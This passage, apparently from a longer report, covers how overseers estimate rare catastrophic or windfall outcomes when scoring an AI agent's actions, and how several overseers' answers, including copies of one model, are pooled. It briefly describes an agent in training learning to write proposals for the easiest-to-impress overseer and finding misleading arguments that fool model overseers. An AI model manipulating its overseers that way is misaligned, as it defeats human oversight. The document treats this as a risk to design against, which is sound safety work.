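In a later and more useful experiment that Collins describes, Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams, 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams that ran a premortem found more risks that a panel rated both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed did. They were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that the planners of the real project had missed. Overseers need this ability, although the experiment used only one scenario.

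Premortems also make people less confident, which is an improvement only if they were overconfident. In another experiment in Collins's review, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did.

The reasons people give may also be hard to act on. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing tended to blame luck or the weather instead of their own skill or effort, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. An overseer can partly guard against this by naming a test or safeguard for each reason listed, which is easy for "the backup does not restore" but hard for "bad luck".

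Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that participants in government can use a premortem to water down a plan or to drag out the process in a futile effort to remove all risk, and that a very low-risk plan may have little upside. The overseer should therefore also assume that the action has succeeded beyond anyone's hopes and explain how. Gandhi used a similar exercise, the "preparade", as a comparison. Miller and Rosenblum kept their premortems quiet and unwritten to avoid leaks, but a firm that trains an agent on the answers needs a written record so that it can check them later.

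Even a careful list will have gaps, and people seldom notice them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches, and found them quite insensitive to what a diagram left out. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, describe the same error: when researchers remove branches, people do not move all of the missing probability to the "all other" branch. If the agent's risk assessment omits the backup, the overseer probably won't make up for it by raising the chance of "other problems", so the overseer should write a list before reading the agent's.

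The way a list divides up the causes matters too. In *Fault Trees*, adding detail to the whole diagram had little effect, but people thought a branch more important when they saw it as two separate branches. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, gives an explanation. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some support s, the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. If event A can happen only as B or as C, and not as both, then

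s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

People therefore tend to judge "the migration loses our data" less likely than "the migration loses our data because the backup is faulty or because the agent deletes it". Their estimates tend to be highest when they judge the two causes separately and add the answers. An overseer may underestimate a risk by never breaking it down, or overestimate it by breaking it down very finely.

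### Asking for the chance and the size separately

For each outcome on the list, the overseer estimates how likely it is and how bad or good it would be. A program then multiplies the two estimates, so the overseer's own weighting of them doesn't affect the score.

An overseer's probability and cost estimates must refer to the same event, which is easy to get wrong. For example, one migration in 50 might corrupt some data, while one in 2,000 destroys the database, at an average cost of $40 million. An overseer who takes "failure" to mean any corruption when estimating the probability, but a destroyed database when estimating the cost, will get an expected loss of $800,000 per migration, which is 40 times too high. Combining the chance of losing the database with the cost of an ordinary repair makes the risk look close to zero.

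A dollar threshold prevents both mistakes. The firm can ask how likely the migration is to cost more than $5 million, and then how much it would cost in that case.

If the chance is too small to judge, the overseer can estimate it from near misses by multiplying the answers to two easier questions: "How often does a migration corrupt data?" and "When it does, how often can't the backup restore it?" The word "when" keeps the overseer from treating the two faults as independent.

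### Describing the size with more than one figure

If you ask an overseer how much damage a failure would do, they will probably picture a typical failure, which in the migration example does less than a third of the average damage. Asking for the average instead may not help, because the average depends on failures that nobody has seen.

The overseer can instead give quantiles, which are the values that stated shares of cases exceed. Two are enough to fit a Pareto distribution. Suppose the overseer says that half of failures would cost more than x₁ and 1 in 100 more than x₂. Since the chance of exceeding x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest failure,

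α = ln 50 / ln(x₂/x₁)

and m = x₁·2^(−1/α). The average cost is αm/(α−1) if α is above 1. With answers of $12 million and $310 million, α is 1.2 and the average is about $40 million.

The result depends heavily on the more extreme answer. The table keeps the median at $12 million and the failure rate at 1 in 2,000, and varies only the cost that 1 failure in 100 exceeds:

| 1 failure in 100 costs more than | Tail index α | Migration's value, no limit on losses | Migration's value, no loss above $1 billion |
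|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.8 | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| $200 million | 1.4 | −$3,000 | −$2,000 |
| $310 million | 1.2 | −$10,000 | −$4,000 |
| $500 million | 1.05 | −$56,000 | −$7,000 |
| $600 million | 1.0 | no finite value | −$8,000 |

Few people could say with confidence whether the worst 1% of failures cost more than $310 million or more than $600 million, yet the second answer implies an infinite average if there is no limit on what a failure can cost. The last column shows why it helps to also ask the most a failure could cost and what would stop it from costing more. With a limit of $1 billion, the four higher answers all lead to a modest loss.

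The overseer should also give a figure in between, such as the cost that 1 failure in 10 exceeds. If a Pareto distribution matches the middle row's answers, that cost is about $45 million. If the overseer says $150 million, either the answers are careless or the losses do not follow a power law, and the program should ask again before calculating anything.

People usually give ranges that are too narrow, so their extreme figure is more likely to be too low than too high, and both catastrophes and windfalls look smaller than they are. The overseer may do better to give the extreme figure first and explain how a loss could reach it. If the typical figure comes first, it can become an anchor, a number that pulls later answers towards itself.

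### How the format changes small probabilities

The most striking evidence on formats comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a survey about human extinction that ran from June to October 2022. It brought together "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and experts on threats such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%.

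In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explains that the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their answers fell between those of the two groups in the tournament, and Karger first wondered whether the institute could simply have asked random people on the internet.

The institute then went back to the same people and showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

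| Who answered, and how | Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the tournament | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, first survey | 5% | 2% |
| Same public, "1-in-X" beside reference events | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimates fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI.

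In a further round, the institute removed the lowest reference probabilities, and several people chose the lowest one left, so their numbers came from the list. Karger suggests that these people may have been badly miscalibrated, or that they may have used the bottom of the list to say they thought the risk was very low.

This shows that the answers depend on the question, but not which version gives better answers. Nobody knows the true chance of extinction, so neither set can be checked against it. Both formats could pull people towards particular numbers. Percentages suggest a range from 1 to 99, and someone who thinks an event very unlikely may stop at 1 or 2. The reference events extend the range, but one of them, the 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president, is suspiciously close to the median answers. The survey can't separate these effects, because the wording and the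 reference events changed together and people were answering for a second time.

Preferring the lower answers because they look more careful would be a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about 1 in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, that comes to about 1 in 13 million, slightly more than the public's estimate of the chance of extinction from all causes. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because an impact might leave survivors, but the public's answer leaves very little probability for extinction from war, disease and everything else.

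The public's relative judgments were steadier. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 40% of their median estimate for the total risk in the first survey and 50% in the second. These ratios need not match any one person's view, but they suggest that people may be better at judging which of two risks is larger than at estimating either.

The lowest probability listed on a form could easily decide what an agent learns from its overseer. Suppose the overseer believes only that a failed migration is very unlikely, and so picks the lowest option. If that option is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $40,000 and the agent learns not to migrate. If it is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $4 and the agent learns to migrate.

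It is uncertain how far this applies to experts. By September 2024 the institute had not repeated the test on experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, speaking personally in a comment on the announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups, since most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it could matter. Even a tenfold shift in experts' estimates would be enough to reverse a decision on the migration.

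The tournament's forecasts are mixed evidence. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts them into yearly risks. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the lowest 5% of forecasts for extinction from any cause were below about 1 in 100,000 for the whole period to 2100. So some forecasters were willing to give very small numbers, but those who answered 1% may not have considered 0.001%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. But people who aren't persuaded by arguments might still give a different number on a different form.

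*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among the institute's plans. Karger told Rodriguez that an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov was finding some formats more accurate than others, but it had data from only a few hundred people, and he did not know whether the result would hold up. Such experiments can use events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning, so researchers can check which format is more accurate.

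Until an overseer's firm has such evidence, it can at least reduce how much the question's format affects the answer. The migration decision depends on whether the failure rate is above or below about 1 in 4,000, so the reference events should lie on both sides of that figure and extend well beyond it. The overseer can first say which events are more likely than the failure and which are less likely, then give a number. A week later, the overseer can answer again using a different list. If the two answers fall on opposite sides of 1 in 4,000, neither is reliable enough to train on, and the firm needs a test or a record instead. If the overseer is an AI model, this check takes seconds because the firm can ask in separate sessions.

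### Allowing for a mistake in the analysis

An overseer may have a convincing argument that a failure is extremely unlikely. Ord and colleagues point out that such an argument gives only the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts a risk at 1 in a million, there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The possibility that the analysis is sound contributes 0.99 in a million and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10 in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance of a mistake. If the analysis had put the risk at 10%, allowing for the same chance of a flaw would have made almost no difference.

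Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. Audits of working spreadsheets have found errors in around 88% of them.

Ord and colleagues sort the possible flaws in an argument into flaws of theory, model and calculation. One of their examples is a safety report on a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The report put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed.

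The argument was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to make that observation if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed the flaw. The corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below 1 in a trillion a year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the action is dangerous.

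A flawed model can give the wrong size for an outcome as well as the wrong probability. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. An overseer who relies on a $1 billion limit for losses should likewise allow for losses above it.

The hardest number to supply is the risk if the argument is wrong. For an agent's action, the overseer can often estimate it by assuming that the safeguard the argument relies on fails. Suppose an engineer argues that a new backup reduces the chance of losing the database to 1 in a million. If the backup doesn't work, every corruption destroys data, and the risk is 1 in 50. A 1% chance that the engineer is wrong then adds 1 in 5,000 to the risk, about 200 times the engineer's figure. If the chance of such a mistake is above 1.2%, the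 migration is no longer worth doing.

If an argument that puts a risk at 1 in a million is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that for a moderate estimate, a flaw could mean the risk is either higher or lower.

Another worry is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. The proposed answer is that where no plausible mechanism exists, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Overseers need the same answer for windfalls, because the formula also raises any tiny chance of success. Unless they require a plausible mechanism, it would assign value to every hopeless scheme whose proposer promises enough money.

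When an overseer doubts an argument, finding another with different weaknesses is better than increasing the allowance. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting a team that tries to demonstrate a danger against one that tries to assess it objectively. For the migration, restoring the backup on a copy of the data is a good check because the result doesn't depend on the engineer's reasoning. The allowance should also cover any routes to failure missing from the overseer's list, so adding a separate figure for "something else" would count them twice.

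### When the questions exaggerate the risk

Suppose the overseer's list has seven ways for the migration to go badly wrong:

- The backup cannot restore corrupted data.
- The agent deletes the backup.
- The corruption reaches the backup before anyone notices.
- The new system loses data after the firm has shut down the old one.
- The agent exposes customer records.
- Faulty records spread to other programs.
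- The service stays down for days.

None of these seems likely, so the overseer gives each a token 1 in 1,000. Together they come to 7 in 1,000, which is 14 times the true failure rate. At $40 million per failure, the overseer's estimate of the expected loss is $280,000 instead of $20,000.

The overseer was right to think of each route. But a probability that sounds negligible still matters when the loss is 4,000 times the saving. To approve the migration, the overseer would have to give the seven routes an average probability below about 1 in 28,000. If the lowest option on the form is 1 in 1,000, a single route is enough to reject the migration, and the agent learns only that its overseer can always think of a way the loss could happen.

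A list of windfalls has the opposite effect. A $100,000 project that could yield $60 million breaks even at a 1-in-600 chance of success. An overseer can therefore justify any such project, however poor, by imagining two ways it could succeed and giving each a 1-in-1,000 chance.

A premortem, which asks people to explain how a failure might happen, can worsen their estimates of rare outcomes, because explaining how an event might happen generally makes it seem more likely. Warning people about this bias probably won't prevent it. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people misjudged how often various causes of death occur, partly because some are easier to remember or imagine. People could not correct for this even when specifically told to avoid it.

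Changing the questions is more promising than warning people. The overseer can first estimate the total chance of losing more than $5 million, and then list the ways this could happen. Next, the overseer merges entries that describe the same accident, removes those that a verified safeguard keeps below $5 million, and estimates the chance of each remaining one. If the sum is many times the first estimate, the overseer has to explain the difference. A new and plausible way to lose the money is a good explanation. If the only change is that the form has more lines, the larger figure is no more trustworthy than the first.

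However, the overseer should not automatically choose the lower figure, because people also overlook possibilities that a list omits. The true figure may well lie between the two, and for the migration it matters whether it is above or below 1 in 4,000.

### The migration and the research project, step by step

For the migration, the overseer starts with the seven routes and combines the four that involve losing data without a working backup into one. Engineers confirm that the agent can't send records outside the firm, that other programs will read only from the old system for a month, and that the firm can switch back within an hour. With these safeguards, none of the other three routes can cost more than $5 million.

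Of the last 1,000 migrations, 20 corrupted some data, and the backup failed in 3 of 120 restoration tests. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 2,000, but with only three backup failures the estimate is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 10,000. The format matters less here because most of the estimate comes from counting.

The overseer estimates that the median failure would cost $12 million and that 1 failure in 100 would cost more than $310 million, and finds nothing that would cap the cost below that. The average cost is then about $40 million. The overseer also allows for a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the backup is useless, which raises the estimated failure rate to about 1 in 1,400.

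| How the overseer values the migration | Failure rate used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures the usual result | none | +$10,000 |
| Gives seven routes 1 in 1,000 each | 1 in 143 | −$270,000 |
| Follows all five steps | 1 in 1,400 | −$18,000 |
| True value | 1 in 2,000 | −$10,000 |

The full procedure gives the right sign and a much smaller error than the token probabilities, but it is still too cautious and would give the wrong sign for a safer migration. Suppose the firm had a better backup that failed to restore data 1 time in 200. The true failure rate would be 1 in 10,000, and the migration would be worth $6,000. The same 1% allowance would raise the estimated rate to about 1 in 3,300 and lower the estimated value to −$2,000. With a 0.5% allowance, the estimated value would be $2,000.

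The overseer probably can't tell a 1% chance of a mistake from a 0.5% chance. Rejecting this migration gives up only $6,000, but a firm with thousands of similar jobs should pay for a more thorough test of the backup instead of debating the allowance.

For the research project, the overseer explains how it could succeed and estimates the chance of each step. The idea has a 1-in-10 chance of working in the laboratory and, if it does, a 1-in-20 chance of becoming a product, so the overall chance of success is 1 in 200. The overseer puts the median yield of a success at $18 million and says that 1 success in 100 would yield more than $460 million. The fitted average yield of a success is about $59 million, so the project is worth about $195,000 after its $100,000 cost.

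An allowance for error works differently here, because 1 in 200 is not an extremely low estimate and the most likely mistake is that the idea can't work at all. A 10% chance that it can't work reduces the project's value to about $166,000, and the overseer should reject the project only if that chance is above about two in three. This makes the windfall easier to judge than the catastrophe, provided that someone other than the project's proposer supplies the numbers.

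### Who has answered such questions

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, college graduates and online volunteers, though the torpedo experiment used managers and engineers. None of them judged an AI agent's proposed actions, and none of their answers were used for training. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott note in *Premortem* (2020) that few researchers have run controlled, randomized experiments on any technique for evaluating plans.

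Overseers also repeat the exercise far more often than most participants did. *Improving Planning* comes somewhat closer to their conditions, with 52 Army cadets planning and carrying out six timed field exercises in teams. They used a premortem for half of the plans and a standard military method for the other half. Six is still far fewer than 500, and by the 500th an overseer may just copy the previous list. The firm should reserve the full procedure for actions with signs of a heavy tail, and ask for a new list whenever the agent's permissions or safeguards change.

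A firm can test the procedure on its own overseers. It can set the failure rates of some actions in a simulated system, give the overseers enough information to work out those rates, and randomly assign half the overseers to answer the five sets of questions and the other half to give a single score. The trial should include many actions that carry no risk of catastrophe. If every action were dangerous, an overseer who exaggerated every risk would appear to have excellent judgment.

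## Combining the answers of several overseers

When several overseers judge the same action, the formula for combining their answers into one score can determine the outcome. Suppose five overseers estimate the chance that the migration fails. Four say 1 in 100,000 and one says 1 in 500. They all accept that a failure costs $40 million on average, so the migration breaks even at a failure rate of about 1 in 4,000.

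| Pooling rule | Pooled chance of failure | Migration's value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 1 in 100,000 | +$9,600 | Approve |
| Geometric mean (multiply the five answers and take the fifth root) | 1 in 35,000 | +$8,800 | Approve |
| Arithmetic mean (add the five answers and divide by five) | 1 in 2,450 | −$6,300 | Reject |

### What each rule assumes about the dissenter

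The median does not depend on how far the dissenter's answer is from the others. If the dissenter had said 1 in 2, the median would still be 1 in 100,000. This is sensible if the odd answer is probably a mistake, such as leaving out a few zeros.

The geometric mean suits overseers who have the same information and differ only by random factors, so that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. This is plausible if they have all read the same report and are struggling to turn "very unlikely" into a number. But one much higher answer has little influence under this rule. Even an answer of 1 in 2 would raise the pooled figure only to about 1 in 11,500, and the firm would still migrate. A single answer of zero, however, makes the geometric mean zero.

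The arithmetic mean treats each answer as equally likely to be the true risk of the migration. The dissenter's answer of 1 in 500 has a one-in-five chance of being right, so it adds 1 in 2,500 to the combined risk, and the other four answers add almost nothing. Ord and colleagues use the same method to allow for the chance that an argument is flawed. The mean makes sense when the dissenter may know something the others don't. The firm should reject the migration even if the dissenter is probably wrong, as long as the chance that they are right is more than about 12%.

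With equal weights, however, overseers who add no new information can change the decision. If eight overseers instead of four had said 1 in 100,000, the arithmetic mean would be about 1 in 4,300 and the firm would migrate, even if the extra four had only read the same report.

The firm should therefore ask for the dissenter's reasons before it pools the answers. The dissenter may have tried to restore the backup 30 times and failed three times. If 1 migration in 50 corrupts data, then 1 in 500 would corrupt data that the backup can't restore, and the others should revise their answers. Or the dissenter may have counted every brief outage as a failure and need to answer again. If the overseers still disagree after this, the firm can apply a pooling rule.

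If the overseers also disagree about the cost of a failure, a program should multiply each overseer's probability by that overseer's cost estimate before averaging. Suppose the dissenter expects a failure to cost $100 million and the others expect $40 million. The average of their five expected losses is about $40,000. Averaging the probabilities and costs separately and then multiplying gives $21,000, because it combines the dissenter's high probability with the others' lower costs.

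### Why averaging best guesses can fail

A probability cannot exceed 1, but a cost estimate has no upper limit. If one of five overseers types $40 billion instead of $40 million, the average estimate becomes at least $8 billion.

Experts appear to make large errors of this kind regularly. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined expert forecasts from several fields for which the true values later became known. The errors of point forecasts, which are single numbers without a range, appeared to have very heavy tails. Cooke concludes that an average of point forecasts gets worse when the panel adds experts or becomes more diverse. When experts give probability distributions instead, both changes improve the panel's statistical accuracy, which is associated with smaller forecast errors. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* also found tails heavier than a bell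 curve's in 73 data sets with over 169,000 estimates and forecasts.

Averaging forecasts from more experts can make the result less accurate if their errors have a power-law tail with index α below 1. The typical error of an average of n independent forecasts then grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α−1), because a larger panel is more likely to include someone who is wildly wrong. With α = 0.8, an average of 16 forecasts is typically about twice as far off as a single forecast. Averaging does help when α is above 1.

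In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) reports results from his earlier analysis of 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels, which measured each error as a multiple of the true value. Averaging the experts' median estimates was barely more accurate than picking one expert at random. Larger panels tended to have larger errors, but the relationship was weak, and the panels answered different questions, so the larger ones may have had harder questions. The error measure also becomes unstable when the true value is close to zero.

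How the answers were combined mattered much more than the size of the panel. Across 49 panels, averaging the experts' medians gave an average error of 1,472 times the true value. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result reduced the average error to 3.8 times the true value.

A few enormous misses account for most of that difference. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared the same methods using a geometric mean, which such misses hardly affect. By that measure, the errors from averaging medians were only 1.46 times as large as those from pooling distributions, so pooling helps moderately on a typical question and far more on a few.

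In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200.

To pool distributions, a program averages the probabilities that the experts give to each range of values. This works much better than averaging the ends of the experts' ranges. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes, whereas pooling the probabilities keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

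For a yes-or-no event such as the failed migration, pooling distributions with equal weights is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. These studies therefore give some support for using the arithmetic mean, although their panels estimated quantities, not the probabilities of very rare events.

Pooling doesn't reduce the effect of one very large answer, though. Cooke's comparisons use the median of the pooled distribution, but an approval score needs its average, which equals the average of the overseers' own averages. The overseer who typed $40 billion would therefore distort the score just as badly. The firm can see how much one person's answer matters by recalculating the score without it. If the decision changes, someone should check that answer, and any limit on losses it relies on, before the score reaches the agent.

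### Giving more weight to better forecasters

Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers. Each expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for about 14 quantities from their field. For an accurate expert, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest.

The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that, if their percentiles were right, the mismatch would be at least as large as the one observed. A second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight comes from the product of the two scores, so an expert can't get a high weight by giving ranges wide enough to contain anything. About three quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 panels would fail a conventional statistical test of their accuracy.

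Critics suspect that differences between experts are mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each panel. Luck alone would put the real panel's average accuracy above 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 panels, but this happened in 20. They estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

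Another criticism is that testing a method on the same questions that set its weights makes it look better than it is. Cooke and colleagues therefore set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 panels. But the weights could be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one split of the questions, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from zero to 100% depending on the split.

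Performance weighting beat equal weighting mainly because its ranges were narrower. Its average score for statistical accuracy was somewhat lower, 0.43 compared with 0.54, though a perfectly accurate forecaster would average only 0.5. Narrower ranges are useful for most forecasts, but they are riskier for an overseer concerned with the tail. Performance weighting can also reduce a lone dissenter's weight to zero based on 14 questions, which are weak evidence of how well anyone judges a 1-in-2,000 event. A firm could reasonably use performance weights for estimates such as the cost of a typical failure, and equal weights for the chance of a catastrophe. It would also need someone to find suitable questions, which can take longer than the forecasting.

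### One champion or a consensus

The research project raises the opposite problem, because only one overseer may see its value. Suppose four overseers put its chance of success at 1 in 10,000 and one puts it at 1 in 50. The project breaks even at 1 in 600. The median and the geometric mean (about 1 in 3,500) both fall below that, so the project would be rejected under either. At the arithmetic mean of about 1 in 245, it is worth about $145,000.

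Venture capital firms make such choices all the time, since most of the young companies they fund fail and a few provide most of the returns. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American firms about how their partners vote, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% let a single partner go ahead whatever the others think, and another 30% allow this unless someone vetoes it. At the next stage, only 20% let a single partner decide, and for mature companies most firms require a majority or unanimity.

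Their model explains why the rule might change. It treats a company's value as the sum of many characteristics, such as its technology, market and managers, and each partner can judge one of them. When these characteristics have heavy tails, an enormous total usually comes from one extraordinary characteristic and many ordinary ones. Only one partner then sees anything exceptional, so a majority vote rejects the company. With thin tails, an outstanding company is usually good in most respects, so a majority will recognize it.

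Malenko and colleagues simulated a five-partner firm that makes 25 investments, using a tail index of 1.7. The chance that at least one investment returned more than ten times its cost was 55.7% if one vote was enough (the champion rule), 20.2% under majority voting and 15% under unanimity. They acknowledge that the simulation exaggerates the difference by assuming that the partners' judgments are independent. It also assumes that partners want the firm to do well. If they care too much about their pet projects, the champion rule performs worse than a rule that requires more votes.

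Changing the rule should also change how people vote. In the model, partners demand stronger evidence before voting yes when one vote is enough. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) describes how the firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson adopted a one-vote rule after missing many successful companies, and warns that changing the number of votes required may not have the intended effect.

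The survey reports what firms say they do and does not show that champion rules earn higher returns. The later version of the paper, *Catching outliers* by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, adds the firms' stated reason for using the rule, which is to catch exceptional companies.

Measured results are less favourable to champions. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, studied an American start-up programme that chose companies by the average of their judges' scores. They compared 48 companies that the programme chose, but would have rejected if it had ranked applicants by their highest single score, with 63 that it rejected but would have chosen under that ranking. The 48 consensus choices were less likely to go out of business and raised money more often, but there was some evidence that the 63 champions' choices included more of the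 very large successes.

However, the programme funded and trained the 48 companies and turned away the other 63, so some of the difference in survival may be due to that help rather than the judges' skill.

*Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) gives more support to champions. Gius studied 2,650 start-ups in 67 competitions, where at least three judges scored each start-up separately. Among companies with the same average score, those that divided the judges more later raised more money, earned higher revenues and more often reached a successful sale or stock market listing. They were no more likely to fail. This held even after he accounted for companies that were strong in one respect and weak in others, so Malenko and colleagues' explanation probably doesn't fully account for the result. Gius thinks that good but unusual ideas both divide opinion and attract fewer imitators.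 About half the sample came from one competition in Arizona, and the finding is a correlation, so it justifies looking again at a divisive project but not approving every one.

A champion also needs some ability to recognize a good project, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* found that the companies one fund chose later raised more money than those it scored and rejected, though the selection was noisy. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) found that the results of venture capital portfolios largely resemble those of random choice within certain constraints.

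Enthusiasm can have irrelevant causes too. In Fitzgerald and Ray's data, judges working alone gave scores 8–11% higher to companies whose founders shared their gender, ethnicity or university. This preference disappeared after judges had interviewed the founders together and discussed them, though each judge still submitted a separate score. A firm could copy this by having overseers discuss a project before each gives a final score.

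Ranking grant proposals by average score can eliminate novel ones in the same way. A proposal that gets one 10 and four 5s averages 6 and loses to one that gets five 7s, even though the reviewer who gave the 10 may be the only one who understands the idea. Reviewers may also prefer proposals that are fairly good in every respect. The risk of blame adds to this caution. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* models experts who suffer when they vote for an innovation that turns out badly, such as members of a drug approval committee after a fatal side effect. Overseers in that position will tend to reject the research project even if they privately think it worthwhile.

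### A rule for catastrophes and a rule for windfalls

When an action could be catastrophic, one overseer with a specific reason to object should be able to stop it until someone has checked that reason. If the overseers still disagree after the check, the firm should average their expected values. Malenko and colleagues' appendix supports letting one overseer stop an action, using the reverse of their main argument. When losses have a heavy tail, a terrible project usually has one terrible characteristic that only one partner can see, so a single objection should be enough to block it.

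When a project could produce a windfall, one overseer should be able to approve it if they can explain how it would succeed and have nothing to gain from it personally. That overseer should not be able to override another overseer's objection that the project could cause a catastrophe. Some venture capital firms allow a similar veto.

Both rules cause false alarms. Suppose each of five overseers has an independent 2% chance of wrongly raising one. Then at least one of them will do so 9.6% of the time. The table compares each rule with following the majority, using the figures from the two examples:

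| | One objector stops a migration | One champion approves a project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | $9,600 in lost savings | $94,000 in wasted spending |
| Average cost per safe migration or poor project | about $920 | about $9,000 |
| Gain when the lone overseer is right | about $70,000 | about $1.1 million |
| The rule pays if the lone overseer is right about more than | 1 migration in 77 | 1 project in 120 |

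Both rules cost much less if the firm can test an overseer's judgment before acting on it. If a $500 restoration test can settle an objection, false alarms cost about $50 per safe migration instead of $920. If a $10,000 trial can expose a hopeless project, the average cost falls from $9,000 to about $1,000. The firm can also limit how many projects each overseer may champion in a year. Without a limit, an agent in training could learn to write proposals for whichever overseer is easiest to impress.

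### When the overseers are copies of one model

A firm that uses an AI model as its overseer can run a hundred copies almost as easily as one. Pooling their answers reduces the effect of random variation between runs but doesn't correct mistakes that every copy makes. If the model always misses the possibility that the agent will delete the backup, every copy will rate the migration as safe, and any pooling rule will return that answer.

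Human experts share errors as well. Cooke's 2025 analysis found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts in where the true values fell within their distributions. If n overseers have equally variable errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent overseers. At 0.39, five overseers are worth about two independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 2.6. Copies of one model could well be more closely correlated than that. At 0.9, even a hundred copies are worth only 1.1. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points in the same direction, since simulated crowds of unbiased forecasters beat most of their members, while real crowds had only a moderate advantage over theirs.

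The firm should therefore count all the copies as one overseer. Suppose the four who said 1 in 100,000 are copies and the dissenter is an engineer. Averaging the model's answer with the engineer's gives about 1 in 1,000, well above the break-even point. If each copy had its own vote, the firm could outvote the engineer just by running eight copies instead of four.

A lone dissenter among the copies needs different treatment. The copies have the same training and information, so the dissenter is unlikely to have special expertise, but it may have noticed a danger that most copies missed. The firm can collect every danger that any copy mentions, give the full list to fresh copies, and ask them to estimate the chance of failure again. Copies can also champion a research project by suggesting how it might succeed, but a hundred copies that favor it still count as one champion. If an agent finds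 a misleading argument that convinces one copy, it will probably convince the rest, so at least one overseer should be a person or an unrelated model.

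## Checking whether estimates of rare outcomes are any good

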